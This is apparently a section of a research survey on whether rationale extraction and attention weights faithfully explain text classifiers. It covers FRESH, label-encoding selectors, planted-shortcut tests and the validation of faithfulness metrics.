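*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) avoids joint training. Its method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary BERT classifier on full texts and scores each word by its attention weight or gradient. It then extracts a fixed share of each text, either the top-scoring words or the top-scoring unbroken passage, and trains a new classifier on the extracts alone. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the extract is used to explain the second one.

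The table shows F1 scores averaged over five runs, for the best variant of each method.

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

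FRESH lost only a point on the film reviews and on MultiRC. It lost 9 points on SST, where 20 percent of a 17-word sentence is three or four words. The older method's main weakness was instability, with its five runs on SST ranging from 0.47 to 0.84, though the best of them beat every FRESH run. The comparison may be unfair to Bastings and colleagues' method, since Jain and colleagues note that zeroing embeddings can disrupt a transformer whose lower layers are frozen, as they were here.

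People could often guess the label from the extracts. Three annotators judged each of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions. On the reviews, they were right 92 percent of the time with unbroken FRESH passages and 99 percent with human rationales. They were also right 84 percent of the time with random passages of the same length, presumably because 30 percent of a 728-word review is more than 200 words. On MultiRC, they were right 69 percent of the time with FRESH passages, 65 percent with random passages and 87 percent with human rationales, so the FRESH passages were little better than random ones. Annotators also found unbroken passages easier to read than scattered words, especially on MultiRC.

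### Deleting after the encoder has read everything

The guarantee depends on deleting words before the predictor's encoder reads them. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, used 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their model uses the numbered paragraphs that describe each case's facts to predict which articles of the European Convention the applicants say a state violated. It first encodes each paragraph separately, then mixes information between paragraphs in two transformer layers, and only then deletes about 70 percent of the paragraphs.

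This is hard attention over hidden states, so a deleted paragraph can still affect the prediction through the paragraphs that remain. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that there is "probably" some leak. Their best version had an F1 score of 70.5 with the selected paragraphs, compared with 73.7 for a model without deletion. When they reversed the mask to keep only the unselected paragraphs, the score was still 55.9, compared with 30.8 for random guessing. This may be partly because the selector missed relevant facts and partly because information had already moved out of the selected paragraphs. The scores may also be too high, because *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) found article numbers in some case descriptions in a benchmark version of this task.

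Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, ruled out such mixing by running BERT on each sentence alone, together with the question or claim. Each sentence $i$ gets its own prediction, with a loss $\ell_i$ and a confidence $c_i$, which is its largest logit. Training minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread. If two sentences have losses of 0.1 and 2, giving them weights of 0.88 and 0.12 makes the total 0.33, and the reverse makes it 1.77. The model thus learns to be confident about sentences that lead to the right label, without any human rationales. At test time, it takes its prediction from the most confident sentence.

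Accuracy on the fact-checking dataset FEVER was 90.1 percent, against 90.2 for ordinary BERT, and on MultiRC it was 66.8 against 67.7. On film reviews it fell from 90.1 to 60.6. Reviews usually contain both praise and complaints, so one sentence out of context can't show which prevailed.

The MultiRC result exposed a shortcut based on word overlap. Every question in that dataset is supposed to require several sentences, yet a model that used only one did almost as well as BERT. When the model predicted that an answer was true, the sentence it selected usually shared many words with the answer. Glockner and colleagues then built a classifier that used only word overlap, and it reached an F1 score of 58.1, compared with 67.3 for BERT. A developer would want an explanation to reveal this kind of defect.

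### What the guarantee covers

With $g$ for the selector and $f$ for the predictor, the whole model is

$$z = g(x) \qquad\qquad \hat y = f(z \odot x)$$

where $z \odot x$ is the text with the deleted words removed or set to zero. If the mask stays fixed, changing a deleted word cannot change the prediction. But the mask depends on every word in the text. Suppose a review reads "superb cast, dull plot", and the selector keeps only "dull". Replacing "superb" with "dazzling" might lead the selector to keep "dazzling" instead, which would reverse the prediction. To rule out any influence from an applicant's name, for example, a developer would have to hide the name from the selector as well.

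The extract doesn't show why the selector kept "dull" and dropped "superb", although that choice determined the label. It also doesn't show how the predictor combines the words it receives. If the extract is "not good", the predictor may have treated "not" as reversing "good", or merely learned that "not" is common in negative reviews. Jain and colleagues point out both limits in FRESH.

A selector could even encode the label in its choice of words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a selector that keeps the first word of a text if it predicts a positive label and the first two if it predicts a negative one, so the predictor only has to count the words. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of selecting a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. In both cases the predictor uses only the selected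 text, so the explanation is faithful to the predictor but useless as an account of the whole model.

Jacovi and Goldberg called such cases "Trojan explanations" in 2021, according to *This Reads Like That* (2023). They proposed predicting from the full text first, then adding words to an extract until the extract alone yields the same prediction. This stops the selector from choosing the label, but it no longer guarantees that the extract contains every word the original prediction depended on.

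### Evidence that selectors signal the label

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the selector kept only a full stop from a positive review of a beer's appearance, and the predictor still labelled the review correctly. They acknowledge that they picked the example for effect. In a broader test, they trained a predictor on a random 10 percent of each review's text, and it reached about 95 percent accuracy. They take this as a sign that predictors can learn from meaningless patterns. But the predictor was much less accurate on new reviews, so it may have memorised its training data.

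Liu and colleagues' second test is more convincing. A third network was trained to select words from each review that would make the predictor choose the wrong label. It succeeded very often against an ordinary predictor, but only about half the time against one trained to treat such selections as uninformative. Some of the successes may have come from selecting real complaints in positive reviews. The extra training improved agreement with human rationales in all nine settings on beer reviews, by up to 9 points of F1, and never lowered accuracy. These experiments used a single random seed.

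Larger encoders can make the extracts worse. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* that replacing a small recurrent network with BERT in the original method lowered agreement with human rationales from an F1 of 41.8 to 32.0 on beer aroma. In 12 percent of test reviews, BERT's prediction was correct even though the extract contained at most a fifth of the words people had marked and at least half of it was punctuation, prepositions and similar tokens. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to BERT's final hidden states, which are so similar that the selector has trouble telling words apart. Their solution uses BERT's earlier layers as the selector and its later layers as the predictor, and raises agreement by up to 17 points over previous methods that used pretrained models.

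#### A test with known answers

The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where the features that matter are known. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) uses generated examples with eleven numbers each. If the eleventh is negative, the label depends on one group of the other numbers, and otherwise on a different group, so the eleventh always matters. A selector trained jointly with the predictor can still delete the eleventh number whenever it is negative. The predictor receives a zero in its place and learns that zero means "negative".

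Ellinson and colleagues prove that a selector can hide the eleventh number in half the examples this way without losing accuracy. INVASE, a jointly trained method, came close to doing so, marking the number as important in only about 51 percent of cases. Without this mistake, it would have found over 99 percent of the important features, rather than 83 to 90 percent. L2X, another jointly trained method, found the number in about 58 percent of cases, but it also missed many other features, so signalling may not be why it missed this one.

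Two remedies brought the median to 100 percent. REAL-x first trains the predictor on examples with random deletions, so the pattern of deletions carries no information about the label during that training. Hide&Seek, the new method, keeps joint training but replaces deleted features with random values drawn from the data, which are hard to distinguish from real ones. However, its masks are fractions, so part of a "deleted" feature still reaches the predictor. Ellinson and colleagues did not test Hide&Seek on text.

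FRESH lies between these approaches. Training never rewards its selector for helping the second classifier, so it doesn't encourage the selector to encode the label in its choice of words. But the first classifier processes the whole text, and if its attention falls on different words depending on the label it predicts, the second classifier can learn that pattern from the extracts. Fixing the length of the extracts only prevents the number of words from revealing the label.

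### An exact guarantee in an image model

In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (November 2026) tested the guarantee in a model that judges from CT scans whether lung nodules are malignant. A learned mask hides about two thirds of the 64 patches in each image. With the mask fixed, changing the hidden patches did not change the output at all in any of the 15 trained models. The mask barely affected accuracy, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.8425, against 0.8428 for the same kind of model without a mask.

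The mask itself could still change. In an earlier version of the model, Parveen and Zia replaced the hidden patches with the values for air and recomputed the mask. The new mask revealed all of those patches and changed the output.

The mask also did poorly as an explanation. Parveen and Zia trained a model on shuffled labels, and its masks resembled those from a model trained on the correct labels as closely as the masks from two ordinary training runs resembled each other. So the masks hardly depended on what the model had learned about malignancy. A likely reason is that training included outlines of the nodules for half the patients, which trained the mask to locate nodules. Methods applied after training, including one based on attention, ranked the patches better. Parveen and Zia conclude that the mask guarantees which patches the prediction could use but doesn't explain how the model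 used them.

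## Do the tests show faithfulness, or only sensitivity to attention?

Most tests show that a prediction depends on the attention weights, which is necessary for a faithful heat map but not enough. A model can pass the permutation test and the usual erasure test even when its weights are highest on the wrong words. Tests with planted signals, where researchers know which words decide the label, come closer to measuring faithfulness, but few researchers have used them on repaired models.

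### A model that passes and still misleads

Suppose an encoder moves every word one position to the right, so that each hidden state holds only the previous word and the first state holds a start marker. In "a superb cast throughout", the state at "cast" holds "superb". Let this state have a logit of 4 and an attention weight of 0.85, and let the other three each have a logit of 0 and a weight of 0.05.

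| Change | Probability of the positive class |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Swap the weights of "a" and "cast" | 0.55 |
| Erase the hidden state at "cast" | 0.50 |
| Delete the word "cast" and rerun the model | 0.97 |
| Delete the word "superb" and rerun the model | 0.50 |

This model does very well in the permutation test. Three quarters of all shuffles move the large weight away from "cast", so the median change in output is 0.42, compared with 0.006 for the review in which Jain and Wallace's model attended to "waste". If the vectors for different words are orthogonal and equally long, conicity is 0.5, the chance level for four states. But the heat map highlights "cast", a word the model doesn't need.

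Erasing the state at "cast" and deleting the word "cast" thus lead to opposite conclusions, and a reader of a heat map wants to know about the word. Bastings and Filippova point out that the Diversity LSTM's quicker decision flips came from erasing representations, so those results are compatible with a model like this one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with a guided network could detect the shifted weights, because a network that processes each word separately would learn little from a high weight on "cast". Wiegreffe and Pinter found that an LSTM's weights guided such a network better than weights the network learned for itself. But this doesn't show that the LSTM itself relied on the words it weighted most heavily.

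Searching for alternative weights has the opposite weakness, because no change to a model or its training can make it fully pass this test. Suppose three words have logits of 3, 0 and −3 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The final logit is 0.9. Weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 also give 0.9, but now the second word has the largest weight instead of the first. With two classes and at least three words that get some weight, such alternatives always exist, however distinct the hidden states are. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) similarly proves that infinitely many sets of weights in a transformer give exactly the same output when a text is longer than the dimension of an attention head.

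### What the tests take for granted

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the existing tests to three assumptions, which they don't necessarily endorse. One, the model assumption, is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely on it when they train a second model to reproduce the first model's predictions with different attention weights. But if "superb" and "verified purchase" always occur together, two classifiers can agree on every review even though one relies on "superb" and the other on "verified purchase".

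Stability tests and searches for different attention weights that leave a prediction unchanged both rely on the prediction assumption, which is that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Erasure tests rely on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently. This assumption fails for a phrase like "not good", because "not" changes what "good" contributes.

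*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains that deleting words to test their importance fails when evidence is redundant. If a review contains "superb" and "excellent" and either is enough for the label, deleting one doesn't change the prediction, so whichever word is deleted first looks useless. Training a new model on the selected words has a related problem, because the new model may reach the same accuracy using a different word from the one the first model relied on.

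Human judgement can't replace these assumptions, because people who could check whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model well enough not to need it. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out tests based on the correct task labels, since a developer needs faithful explanations of wrong predictions too. They illustrate the danger with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

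They argue for degrees of faithfulness because an explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. On this view, attention might be faithful enough for short reviews in a tied single-layer LSTM but not for long ones in a three-layer LSTM. Researchers have not yet agreed on how much faithfulness is enough.

### Texts that the model never saw

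Deleting words creates texts unlike those in the training data. Bastings and Filippova note that the predicted probability may then fall because the input is odd rather than because evidence is missing. Sufficiency tests are especially prone to this problem because they may reduce a sentence to two or three disconnected words. This may partly explain why Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency didn't predict which rationales would help a model.

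*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a remedy in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a given set of interventions, within a tolerance, and training must have covered the altered inputs or states that those interventions produce. This makes the test fairer, but training on texts with the model's own explanation removed would have the same weakness as training directly on comprehensiveness. Deleting words at random during training would make short texts familiar to the model without rewarding any particular explanation.

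A model's accuracy also affects the results of these tests. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found that several language models performed close to chance on inference and fact-checking before fine-tuning. A model that gives nearly every text the same label will seldom change its decision, whichever words one masks. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that low accuracy explains some of the inconclusive results in earlier work.

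### Scoring each model on itself

Task-Scaling and salience-guided training may simply have made models' decisions easier to flip. The same doubt applies to the other methods, because nearly every comparison in this field tests each model's attention on that model alone.

A fairer comparison would adapt the rescaling in *Normalized AOPC* and place attention between a random order and the best order one can find, separately in each model. With $F$ for the fraction of words deleted before the decision flips, the score could be

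$$G = \frac{F_{\text{random}} - F_{\text{attention}}}{F_{\text{random}} - F_{\text{best}}}$$

This score is 0 when attention does no better than chance and 1 when it matches the best order. Suppose the ordinary model needs 70 percent of the words deleted in random order, 44 percent in order of attention and 10 percent in the best order. Its score is 0.26/0.60, or 0.43. If the changed model needs 45, 30 and 10 percent, its score is 0.15/0.35, which is also 0.43. The usual comparison would show an improvement from 44 to 30 percent, all of which came from the model rather than the attention order. Finding the best order exactly takes too much computation for long texts, so in practice $F_{\text{best}}$ would come from an approximate search.

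A useful second check would be to delete words from the changed model's input in the order given by the ordinary model's attention. If the decision flips just as soon as it does when the order comes from the changed model's own attention, the change has made the model easier to explain but has not improved its attention. Both models should also have the same training with random deletions, so that neither is more used to short texts.

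Sparse attention is also hard to compare with softmax because some newer tests disturb each word in proportion to its score, so they can remove very different amounts of information for the two methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes correcting for the expected loss of information. Without such a correction, a comparison of softmax with sparsemax could mostly reflect how widely the weights are spread.

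### Gradients as a yardstick

Comparing attention with gradients avoids deleting anything, but it assumes that the gradients are right. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested this assumption by planting shortcuts in real datasets. They inserted new tokens into copies of the texts and set the labels according to those tokens. They checked that the trained model classified the modified test texts almost perfectly, while a model trained only on the original data scored 50 percent. The first model must therefore have used the planted tokens.

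The table shows precision on SST. To measure it, we take as many top-ranked tokens as there are planted tokens and compute the share that were planted. In the simple case, one token decides the label. In the paired case, that token affects the label only if a second planted token is present, so a good explanation should rank both highly.

| Method | LSTM, simple | LSTM, paired | BERT, simple | BERT, paired |
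|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient × embedding | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

No gradient method was reliable for both models. The length of the gradient was nearly perfect for BERT but found only about half of the paired tokens in the LSTM, the kind of model used in most attention experiments. On the longer IMDb reviews, the score for the gradient multiplied by the embedding fell from 1.00 in the simple case to 0.35 in the paired one. These figures come from single training runs, but the differences are large. So when attention and gradients disagree, the gradients may well be wrong.

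The experiment also shows how much unnatural inputs can affect the results. For BERT in the paired case, LIME's precision was 0.88 when it replaced words with an unknown-word token and 0.62 when it used BERT's mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning included the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

Methods other than attention don't agree with one another very well either. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every such method defines importance through its own assumptions. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues also found little agreement and argued against using consistency between methods as a criterion.

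### Why repair attention when other methods exist?

Bastings and Filippova ask why not simply use gradients or another saliency method, such as word deletion, to estimate how much each input word mattered. They see no reason to use attention when a model developer wants to know which words a prediction depended on. They cite a study in which saliency methods aligned words better than attention even in translation, where attention matters most.

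They admit that some saliency methods are unreliable, and they allow that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as helping people finish a task faster. Bibal and colleagues reply that models already learn attention to improve performance, so it would be convenient if the same weights explained the prediction. They add that the debate has led to useful repairs. Those repairs show that the research was productive, but not that a developer should choose attention.

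The strongest reply concerns cost, and the best evidence for it is recent. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used attention to predict how removing part of a prompt would change a language model's answer. They give a piece of text $s$ the score

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to $s$ while the model writes the answer. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ say how far to trust each head. To learn them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random halves of the prompt 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, at a cost of about 64,000 runs of the model.

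After that, explanations take little compute. Fast implementations of attention don't store the weights, so they have to be recomputed, but this took less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of a backward pass. The scores were consistently better than those from gradients and about as good as those from methods that remove text dozens of times for every answer. A plain average over all heads did poorly in one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini.

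This is a good way to reduce computation, but the evidence has two limits. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained and tested the coefficients on the same kind of intervention, and they compared their method with only one of several gradient methods, the size of the gradient. Their result also weakens the case for changing models to make attention explain predictions, because they left the language models unchanged, and attention in an ordinary model can evidently be informative if one learns how to combine it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) takes a related approach, looking for the heads that matter to a classifier's output and breaking down what each contributes.

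Another reply is that developers can shape attention during training. They can also train gradient-based maps, as the experiments with supervised Grad-CAM maps and with the gradient multiplied by the input showed. Training attention is simpler and takes less compute, since it doesn't require differentiating a gradient. This advantage matters only if the model then relies on the words that its attention highlights.

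### Planted signals

To test attention itself, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles now predicted the label, so a model with high accuracy had to be using them.

A bidirectional LSTM with attention reached over 97 percent accuracy, yet the articles that decided the label received only 8.6 percent of the attention, close to their 7.9 percent share of the words. Across 11 training runs, they received 10.3 percent on average. In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review decided the label. They received 15.9 percent of the attention on average, but the standard deviation was 25.7 points, so a heat map from one training run is a poor guide to the next.

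Leakage is a likely explanation. Once the LSTM has read "the", it can carry the answer to all later states, and the classifier can use any of them.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two methods that select words before prediction: the 2016 method that samples masks and the 2019 method that uses continuous masks. Both selected the articles almost perfectly, except for one model that tended to pick the first few words. When some articles were irrelevant, the sampling method missed some relevant ones and selected irrelevant ones instead. These results are the most direct evidence that a repair improves on ordinary attention for text, although the researchers had set the selection length close to the true share of articles.

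#### Planting words that mean nothing

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, tested for combinatorial shortcuts by adding four uninformative tokens, A, B, C and D, to every IMDb review. They allowed attention only on these tokens and the first five words. The table shows the percentage of attention on the four tokens in the training data, averaged over ten runs.

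| Network after attention, label | Ordinary | Random weights first | Reweighted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, positive | 68.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Simple sum, negative | 93.5 | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| Recurrent, positive | 17.0 | 2.6 | 20.5 |
| Recurrent, negative | 85.2 | 15.7 | 20.8 |

With the simple sum, ordinary attention put 68.0 percent of its weight on A in positive reviews and spread it over the other three tokens in negative ones. The scores that set the weights were computed from the whole review, so the weights came to encode the label. One remedy is to train the rest of the network with random attention weights, freeze it, and then train attention. The other is to weight each example by $P(y)/P(y \mid m)$, where $m$ is its set of attention weights, so that examples whose attention reveals the label count for less. Both helped a great deal, except in one of the four cases, where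 reweighting slightly raised the share.

These tokens are useless for the task, but the ordinary model did use them. Its heavy weight on A accurately reflected what reached the classifier, but didn't show which words had caused the model to attend to A. The remedies therefore changed how the model worked as well as its heat maps.

#### The missing experiment

Other planted tests suggest that attention identifies important inputs better when nothing mixes the inputs beforehand. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) reports high weights on the important tokens when attention works directly on word embeddings. When the inputs were separate photographs, Pandey and colleagues found that sparsemax improved the focus in one set-up but not in another. In *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022), Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez used artificial sets of items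 and found that attention often reflected the items' importance, but sometimes failed to do so without any drop in accuracy. They recommend combining several trained models.

There appears to be no published test of this kind for the Orthogonal LSTM, the Diversity LSTM, tying or Task-Scaling. The beer reviews with altered articles would suit all four methods. If tying works as intended, most of the attention should move to the articles. The conicity penalty might make the weights matter more without moving attention to the articles, and Task-Scaling might succeed only with weights multiplied by their gradients. A second test with paired tokens would be needed, because a method that succeeds with one planted word may fail with two.

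### Testing the tests

Researchers have begun to check whether measures of faithfulness work. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited language models to produce pairs of explanations, one known to be faithful and the other known to be unfaithful. A good measure should score the faithful one higher. Every measure they tested often failed to do better than chance on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several steps.

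They studied explanations written in sentences, so the result doesn't carry over directly to heat maps. A similar check would be easy to build for attention. The encoder that moves every word one position to the right would be the unfaithful example, and an encoder that keeps each word in place would be the faithful one. The permutation test and state erasure couldn't distinguish the two. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since each measure rests on different assumptions and conclusions can change with the task and the model.
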